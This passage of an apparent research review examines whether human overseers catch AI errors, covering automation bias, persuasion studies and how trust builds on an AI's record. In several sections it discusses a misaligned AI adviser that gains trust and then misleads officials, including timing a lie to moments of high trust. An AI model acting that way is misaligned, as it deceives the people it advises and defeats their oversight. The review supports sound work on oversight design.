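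Some of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than those with favourable views and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of the sceptics may explain their success. They also had an advantage in this test because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. With a tool that was right nine times in ten, their false alarms might have outweighed the errors they caught.

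The type of error made a larger difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented values and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. One figure was correct, but participants could recognise this only if they knew two methods of accounting for purchased electricity, and just 21% judged it correctly. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. This fits Bainbridge's point about skill, since trying harder doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to recognise an error.

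### Too little reliance

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own wrong judgment. Psychologists call the unwarranted rejection of automated advice "algorithm aversion". Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-workers that people become more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it performs better than humans overall.

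Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI adviser (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the count seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

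*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives better evidence that people can rely on AI too little. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true, and a participant who always answered "true" to those would be right about 90% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants did worse than if they had simply followed it.

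The participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates but were too confident in their own knowledge. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as human-factors researchers would expect, but this made their own judgments only slightly worse. The statements came from a database with known answers and the participants were untrained, so professionals doing familiar work might behave differently.

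People may also accept advice selectively. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants in the Netherlands predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice.

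They then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The researchers suggested that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to such bias. Civil servants elsewhere, or the same ones some years later, might be less careful.

Dutch police officers were selective in another way, trusting and following a machine's recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. Explaining the system's recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these might catch a machine's error when it conflicts with what they expect, but they offer little protection when their expectations are wrong in the same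 way.

### Telling automation bias from reasonable deference

An experiment that counts only harmful reversals can make a sensible person look biased. Suppose a referee working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, a tool gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the referee can't tell which of the tool's drafts are wrong and approves them all, 7 cases go from right to wrong (70% of the tool's 10 errors) and 27 go from wrong to right (30% of its 90 correct drafts). The referee's errors fall from 30 to 10, yet on the measure that Rosbach and colleagues used, the referee has an automation bias rate of 7%, the same as the pathologists. The pathologists had 38 harmful reversals and 29 helpful ones, which looks much worse than the referee's 7 and 27.

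When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure and found an average of 0.51. They cite earlier research in which people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.3.

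They also cite a benchmark weight of 0.5 for rational use of independent, well-intentioned advice, but this is right only when the adviser is about as accurate as the person receiving the advice. Suppose the expert's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, and both sets of errors are unbiased and unrelated to each other. The best weight for the AI's estimate is then 0.8 (2² ÷ (2² + 1²)), so an expert who gives it 0.5 relies on it too little. If the AI's errors are instead twice as large as the expert's, the best weight is 0.2, and the same expert relies on it too much.

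An average weight also doesn't show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Researchers can test this by taking the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and comparing how often the person followed right and wrong advice. Someone who follows 80% of the right advice can barely tell the two apart if they also follow 75% of the wrong advice, but can do so fairly well if they follow only 20% of it. The pathologists showed some of this ability. The AI's predictions shifted their estimates less when those predictions were further from the truth than the pathologists' own first estimates, but still had some effect.

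The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from cases where people had enough information to answer the question themselves. In the flight simulator, participants could see indicators that were always right, so they couldn't defend a wrong action by pointing to the aid's good record. A referee whose file contains the current rule is in the same position. But if a tool misjudges which of two witnesses is telling the truth, the file may not show which one is, and approving the draft may be a reasonable mistake.

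Experimenters can also give two groups identical advice and tell one group that it came from a person. If both groups follow it equally often, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found, then people are deferring to advice in general, not just to machines. In that case, replacing an AI adviser with a human expert wouldn't make officials any more careful. The AI adviser could still do harm, because a single system can give the same wrong advice to thousands of officials.

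### What a required human check can hide

Governments often require a person to review what an algorithm recommends. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

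Some of this evidence concerns deference. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. But Green also describes people overruling algorithms badly. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. They also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. A rule encouraging officials to disagree with the algorithm more often would not fix this.

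Green also argues that requiring a human check can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. Officials who would hesitate to let an algorithm decide alone may adopt it because a person has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to put such a system into use.

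Courts have relied on human discretion in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useless if it can never change a sentence and needs to be good enough to change one if it can.

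Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, partly through experiments showing that staff can oversee it, and then to seek public approval. The case for this holds even though human oversight sometimes works, because results vary so much between tasks and people that an agency can't assume its own staff will oversee an algorithm well. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the senior radiology residents also resisted bad advice well. Some departures from an algorithm may also be better than they look, since a judge may be weighing something that a risk score leaves out.

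Nevada's requirement that nine in ten of the tool's rulings be correct tests only the tool's drafts. Even if the tool passes easily, referees could catch most of its remaining errors or hardly any.

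## The view that persuasion has narrow limits

Some cognitive and political scientists think people are much harder to mislead than either of these views implies. Much of their evidence comes from advertising, propaganda and election campaigns, where a stranger addresses a large audience that is paying little attention. An official who consults the same AI system every day is in a different position, and some of the sceptics' arguments apply to that official much better than others.

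### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Speakers can often gain by misleading their listeners, so if listeners had no defence, listening could do them more harm than good. Trust therefore depends on vigilance, much as people can walk through a crowd because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

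Listeners judge a speaker's competence (whether she knows the subject) and benevolence (whether she means to share what she knows). Both depend on the situation. An expert on Japanese prints is a good source of advice about them, but less so when she is trying to sell one. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds already preferred informants who had been right before, and four-year-olds could predict that a dishonest informant would say something false.

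In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail. In an early 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that people first compare a claim with what they already know, so someone who hears that there is an elephant in the garden notices the clash at once. A claim that fails this check can still succeed if it comes with a good argument or from a source the listener trusts, but an advertisement usually has neither. Mercier thinks people more often trust too little than too much.

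These checks protect an overseer best against claims that conflict with something the overseer knows. A football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham would have seemed plausible to a police officer, as would a draft's statement to a referee that a claimant missed a deadline in March. Such claims pass the plausibility check whether or not they are true. The adviser's record then satisfies the overseer about its competence, leaving only its benevolence to judge. People judge benevolence largely from incentives, as when poker players ignore an opponent's advice to fold, but few officials could say what incentives an AI system has.

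Vigilance also takes effort. Sperber and colleagues accept that people therefore often rely on general impressions of trustworthiness instead of judging each speaker on each topic. They also think people make very little effort when a statement doesn't matter to them. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw whether each was true. When something distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe first and check afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was, and that the effect disappeared in later experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

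That reply is less reassuring about oversight than about everyday life, because a false statement made to an overseer often matters mainly to someone else. Professional duty may still motivate overseers to check statements carefully, though a long queue of cases makes this harder.

In the same interview, Mercier agreed that tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds, the opposite of what believers in brainwashing would expect. This and the human-factors finding that busy supervisors let a machine's errors through can both be true, because keeping an existing opinion protects only people who have one. A tired referee who has already formed a view of the case may stick to it, but one who opens the AI's draft first has no earlier view to keep, and signing the draft is easiest.

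Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that making chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that bypass epistemic vigilance, even if they are accurate and nobody intends to deceive. *Book Review*, an essay on the site Traditions of Conflict, raises a doubt about Mercier's book that is not limited to AI. It accepts that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but disputes that their vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful.

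People might also become more careful as AI systems mislead them. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people will come to trust models less if the models' answers contain made-up facts. This is plausible for the public, since millions of users can tell each other about errors and journalists can report the worst cases. But a single official advised by an AI would first have to discover the falsehood, which is difficult if the AI lies once in 200 claims.

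### What election campaigns achieve

The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments and added nine new studies, in which canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps. The best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. For contact in the last two months, the earlier experiments suggested that campaigns persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. The researchers compared voters who received the contact with similar voters who didn't, and opponents had no way to target only one group, so rival campaigns can't have hidden a larger effect by cancelling each other out.

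Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most of them choose between candidates by party label. Campaigns did better when one of these conditions was missing. In ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and see no party label, contact shifted the vote by about 3 percentage points on average. The estimate for primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, was higher but too imprecise to rule out zero. Contact many months before a general election also changed opinions at first, but the effect faded.

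There were exceptions even in general elections. Working America, the organisation that ran the nine canvassing studies, used early experiments to find which voters were persuadable, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition.

All of this evidence concerns only how contact and advertising affect mass opinion. Kalla and Broockman did not test whether a candidate could win votes by changing position on an issue. Their explanation is more useful for understanding oversight than the average effect they found. A legislator voting on a famous partisan bill resembles a general-election voter, and an AI adviser would probably struggle to change that vote. A referee deciding whether a worker resigned or was fired has no party label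 to go by and may see only one summary of the evidence. Kalla and Broockman's reasoning suggests that persuasion could have more effect on the referee.

### Reach, attention and prior opinion

Mercier's main reason for not worrying about AI was that people have little attention to spare. The internet already holds more articles on any topic than anyone will read, so another thousand would make little difference. Suppose one in 100 people who click on an article finish it, and it changes the minds of one in 20 who do. The article then persuades one in 2,000 of those who click. Making it twice as convincing would raise that only to one in 1,000.

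This limits how much AI-written articles can change public opinion, but it hardly applies to an official who reads the system's output as part of the job. Mercier allowed that conversation could be more powerful than print. He said the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could answer each reader's objections in person. Mercier couldn't see how to do this for large numbers of people, who don't have the time, and acknowledged knowing little about language models. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and an official with an AI adviser may talk to it all day.

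Mercier also agreed with the interviewer that AI persuasion would probably level off not far above the most persuasive humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The most persuasive human, a debater who had also received coaching, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

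So the limit on persuasion is higher than the best human persuaders reach, at least in writing. But an effect of 13.9 points is still far short of being able to convince anyone of anything, and a sceptic could fairly say that AI's 4-point lead counts as "not far above" the best humans. The researchers also paid participants, which removed the limit on attention, as an official's job does, but these volunteers still differed from officials in other ways.

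Prior opinion clearly limits how far an adviser can sway an individual official. Suppose a politician thinks there is one chance in 100 that a longtime aide is disloyal, and an adviser is nine times as likely to accuse a disloyal aide as a loyal one. After an accusation, the politician should put the chance at only about 8%. For a stranger whose loyalty seemed a toss-up, the same accusation would raise it to 90%. However, this protection weakens as the adviser's record improves. If the adviser were 100 times as likely to accuse a disloyal aide as a loyal one, the politician should put the chance that the longtime aide is disloyal at about 50%.

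*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* answers the objection about prior opinion differently. People resist claims that threaten their identity or interests, but an adviser can often present a request in a way that doesn't, for example as something that will help the politician's constituents and chances of re-election. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who opposed a policy ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

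They also found that AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less). This is weak evidence that expertise protects against AI, because the lead could shrink even if AI moved both groups equally. Most officials also know far more about their own field than a well-informed member of the public does, so the result may not extend to them.

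### Larger models and single messages

Once a language model can write coherently and stay on topic, making it larger may not make a single message much more persuasive, so today's limits may also apply to larger future models. In a study published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 720 messages about American political issues, written by 24 language models of very different sizes, on about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Much of the difference seemed to come from whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic.

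The finding concerns mass opinion and messages that readers can't reply to. An official, however, can question an AI adviser and receives thousands of messages from it over a year. Larger models also tend to give better advice, so a newer system could gain influence over the official by being more useful, even if its writing were no more persuasive than its predecessor's.

### Human advisers have their own aims too

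A commenter on the essay about misaligned AIs argued that politicians already take advice from technical experts who don't share all their aims. Some of these experts exaggerate the threats their field studies, and some have political biases. They have considerable influence, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but this hasn't been fatal to democracies. The commenter expected roughly the same from AI advisers, with low confidence, unless events became so hard to follow that politicians had to defer even with help from rival advisers. The commenter also doubted that developers would let their systems answer without restrictions on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned.

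Cody Rushing, who wrote the essay, replied that human advisers have done limited damage partly because each one struggles to influence many decision-makers. Politicians have also done most of the important thinking themselves, such as checking whether a claim is true, what the adviser stands to gain and what critics say. Rushing expects AI systems to take over much of this thinking because they will act as both executive assistant and trusted adviser.

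When many people rely on the same AI system, it is more likely to mislead a majority of them at once than separate advisers would be. Suppose each of nine committee members has a separate adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10% chance of misleading its member on some vote. The chance that five or more members are misled is about one in 1,100. If all nine use the same AI system, and it has a 10% chance of misleading them all together, the chance is one in ten. The average number of misled members is the same in both cases.

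How far this applies depends on how governments buy and use AI. Nine members using nine different systems would be closer to having human advisers, unless the systems shared the same faults. Neither Rushing nor the commenter offered data on this. Democracy's survival is also a weak test of advisers, since a misled official can cause serious harm without threatening democracy. The commenter asked what catastrophe AI advice might cause that human advice hadn't. Rushing had no particular one in mind, but suggested that many decisions could add up to a catastrophe even if no single one was catastrophic.

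The commenter accepted that politicians would be strongly tempted to defer on every strategic question to systems as capable as those in Rushing's scenario. But the commenter thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for this, because the temptation comes from the systems' competence rather than from skill at changing minds.

On the loose definition, an official who believes a false claim because the adviser is usually right has still been persuaded. But the commenter's distinction matters for testing, because a developer who measured only how well a system argues could approve a plain-spoken adviser that officials follow without question. Deferring to competence also differs from the inattention that human-factors researchers describe, since an official may think hard about a decision and still conclude that the adviser knows best.

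### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations about several questions of fact:

- **Does a good record make people follow later advice that is wrong?** Rushing's argument depends on this. Sceptics would expect people to follow a trusted source more, but to stop when a claim clashes with what they know.
- **Do overseers check plausible claims from a source that is usually right?** Human-factors researchers expect checking to decline even among experts. Mercier's account implies that some checking is automatic, though it may catch only claims that seem implausible.
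- **Does it matter how well the system argues?** If officials mostly defer, a bare recommendation should work nearly as well as a detailed case for it. If arguments do much of the work, then the number of claims and how well they fit the person could matter a great deal.
- **Do expertise and responsibility protect officials?** Most persuasion experiments have used members of the public, while the studies of radiologists found that experience helped in some tasks and only partly in others.
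- **How much of what an official learns comes through one system?** Rival advisers can correct a false claim only if they notice it and the official hears from them.
- **Does a change of opinion last until the official has to act?** A shift that fades in a month may not matter for a vote next year, but a referee may sign a ruling minutes after reading the draft.

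## Does a record of right or wrong answers change how far people follow an AI?

Cody Rushing's argument about the politician and the adviser assumes that an AI earns trust by being right and can then abuse it. Recent experiments support part of this. A good record makes people easier to mislead if someone has confirmed that the earlier answers were right. But people also follow AI systems that have no record, or that have a bad record nobody has told them about.

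### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. For example, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to the adviser's answer.

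In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 similar students received no feedback. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time.

The third experiment was a harder test of the adviser's influence. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For each student, they chose a fifth question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on that question. Some students saw only a one-line recommendation each time instead of having a conversation.

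The table shows how many participants took the adviser's side on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident participants, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: confident participants, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
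| 3: confident participants, one-line advice | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: confident participants, one-line advice | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong adviser's 10-point lead in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. With feedback, participants followed the always-wrong adviser much less.

The design partly explains why participants couldn't judge the adviser for themselves. Every adviser agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagreed on two. The always-right adviser agreed with the participant's correct answers and the always-wrong one agreed with their mistakes, but a participant who didn't know which answers were correct saw the same pattern from both. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people did learn, without feedback, which advisers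 were reliable. In one, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if they are usually right themselves.

A skilled overseer could also learn how accurate an AI tool is from how often it agrees with them, but slowly. Suppose a referee is right 80% of the time and decides each case before reading the tool's draft. If there are two possible rulings and the referee's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, a tool that is right 90% of the time would agree with the referee in 74% of cases, and one that is right 70% of the time would agree in 62%. Suppose the referee has the more accurate tool but starts out thinking it equally likely to be either. The referee would need about 93 cases on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is the more accurate one. Learning the correct answer after each case would cut this to about 26. A referee who reads the draft first learns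 much less from agreement, because the draft may have influenced their ruling.

### What a confirmed record adds

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that people can gain trust in an AI adviser, although the researchers conclude that trust starts high and is lost rather than gained. An adviser that had given four right answers talked 67% of participants out of a correct belief when feedback had confirmed those answers, compared with 38% when nobody had confirmed them. The researchers didn't set out to test this comparison, but they had assigned the feedback at random. Feedback therefore seems to protect people against an adviser that is often wrong, but make them more vulnerable to one that gives good advice until an important case, as the enemy does in Sobel's model.

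The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, using 386 adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser. Everyone making decisions received feedback. After four correct answers, the AI persuaded 90% of participants on the fifth question, compared with 55% when half its earlier answers had been correct. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often knew little about the questions, so they may have explained even correct answers badly and earned less credit for them.

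The paper's headline comparison, 83% success for AI and 65% for humans, includes conversations in which the adviser and participant agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, the AI succeeded 83% of the time and humans 50%. The human advisers were members of the public, so the gap doesn't show that people prefer AI to expert advice.

Participants sometimes followed advisers they said they didn't trust. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its side in the last conversation. Indecision explains part of that figure, since the researchers estimated that about 40% of participants who were this unsure would have switched by chance. Participants also couldn't tell why the adviser had been wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate instructions to mislead as about equally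 likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). An overseer who couldn't tell these causes apart might ask the developer to fix a system that should be withdrawn.

These experiments are limited evidence about officials. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and the five short conversations took place in one sitting. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the adviser, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

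### When the truth had an advantage

Feedback matters more because false claims are not always harder to defend than true ones. Jones and colleagues found that they were harder to defend only when people were already confident in their answers. When participants had been 50% confident, the AI was about 1 percentage point more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points.

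Most of this came from people who were confident and right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success against them fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. This fits Mercier's view that people check claims against what they know, but few answers were both confident and right. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. The researchers had picked hard questions, so a professional's confidence may be a better guide to whether they are right.

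The advantage also depended on discussion. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, among participants without feedback, one-line recommendations succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. In conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. Some false positions become hard to defend when someone has to explain them. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine. AI advisers told to argue for day five stopped doing so in 54% of those conversations.

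Noticing a false claim didn't make participants warier of its source. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, 53% of participants who disagreed with the always-wrong adviser switched to its answer during the first four conversations, compared with 83% for the always-right adviser. By the fifth conversation, participants followed both equally. The researchers suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

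### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on cognitive surrender, the habit of accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this kind involves a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

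In the first experiment, participants without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. Average confidence rose from 65% to 77% with the chatbot, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly among participants who happened to face more wrong answers.

Press accounts differ on how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives 80%, while *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* quotes an Ars Technica article that gives 73.2%. Both numbers are in the paper. The 80% figure (79.8% before rounding) comes from the first experiment, and the 73.2% figure combines all the experiments, including participants who were hurried or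 paid for accuracy.

Both also count only the questions on which participants opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 52.8% of the questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, and followed its answer 79.8% of the time when they did. They therefore consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where it was set to be wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by describing the 25-point gain and 15-point loss as the effect of consulting the chatbot, when those figures include people who never opened it.

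In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy on a question answered without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one when they had the limit.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the researchers combined payment with feedback, we can't tell which one helped. The chatbot erred at random, so participants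 couldn't use its record to identify wrong answers and had to work through the problems themselves. An official can't always do that when the advice depends on facts that only the AI has examined.

### Influence without a record

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose an AI model that was nearly always wrong about these details. In one experiment, participants without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

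Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones helped a little. In the fourth of the five experiments, participants saw a reminder of the stakes before every question. Those with AI access declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without stakes, while those with no AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many workplace tools.

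The AI had given these participants no reason to think it knew about films, but producing an answer was enough to influence them. This matters for oversight because "I don't know" is often the correct response when a file contains little information. A referee who would have asked for another document might not do so if a draft already reaches a conclusion.

Participants may still have trusted the AI because of other chatbots' records. Most people have used chatbots that answered ordinary questions well, and could reasonably expect another one to do the same. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was an AI, but 94% of those who had talked to an AI guessed correctly. The high initial trust could come from fluent answers or from past experience with other systems, and no experiment here separates the two. In either case,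 an official may defer to a new adviser long before anyone has checked its work, so a record of accurate predictions is one source of influence but not a requirement for it.

### From current trust to the next decision

Trust also varies from one decision to the next. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 cases, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

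The higher people rated their trust in the AI, the more often they switched to its answer the next time they disagreed with it. Correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 in the three groups, but they compare averages at each level of trust, so individual decisions were harder to predict. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. This part of the study had only 20 doctors, and the researchers didn't assign trust at random, so doctors who trusted the AI more may also have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

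Knowing when people's trust was high would help an AI adviser time a lie. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to estimate trust from people's interactions with the AI, but none was accurate enough to identify when trust was high.

Trust may also depend on how hard the task was that the AI got wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier findings that people judge a system to be less accurate when it fails at an easy task than when it fails at a hard one. If so, an AI adviser that misleads an official only on hard questions may lose less trust than one that fails on easy questions, even if the hard questions matter most.

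### Better tools and less checking

A good record can also make people check an AI's answers less without making any particular answer more convincing. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematical skill. The candidates' maths scores were known from an international survey, so each choice had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Dell'Acqua gave the others an AI and told them how good it was.

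Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with a worse AI. The effect came from experienced recruiters, who could improve on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was very good. Experienced radiologists have been found to resist wrong suggestions, but here experience didn't stop people from making less effort when they knew the tool was strong.

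Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort but always reveals the truth. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and the effort of checking subtracts 0.15. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking is worth 0.85 and accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth 0.80 on average, so the reviewer checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves to 90%, accepting is worth 0.90, so the reviewer stops checking and one decision in ten is wrong. At 99%, one in a hundred is wrong. As the AI improves, final decisions can therefore get worse before they get better. The reviewer is better off with each improvement, but the people affected by the decisions may not be.

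Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a theoretical result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. For example, suppose a check takes $5 worth of effort and a reviewer earns a bonus only for catching an error. If one draft in ten is faulty, a $50 bonus covers the cost of checking on average. If one in a hundred is faulty, the bonus has to be $500.

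People also choose how much to check. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described checking less when they were rushed, thought little was at stake or felt confident in the AI. One recalled that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A more accurate tool makes fewer such errors, so its users get fewer reminders to check.

### Which overseers get feedback

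The students who learned to distrust a bad adviser received a clear, correct verdict after every conversation. Few overseers get anything like this:

- **People reviewing an AI agent's code** may learn of some errors within minutes, when automated tests fail. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. Feeling sure is no substitute, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found when a new display of an agent's work made people faster and more confident at finding errors but not meaningfully more accurate.
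- **Radiologists** can learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious scan showed cancer. If they and the AI both miss a tumour, they may not find out unless the patient comes back, so they see more of the AI's false alarms than of its misses.
- **Benefits referees and asylum caseworkers** hear about some mistakes through appeals, often long afterwards. Many people who lose never appeal.
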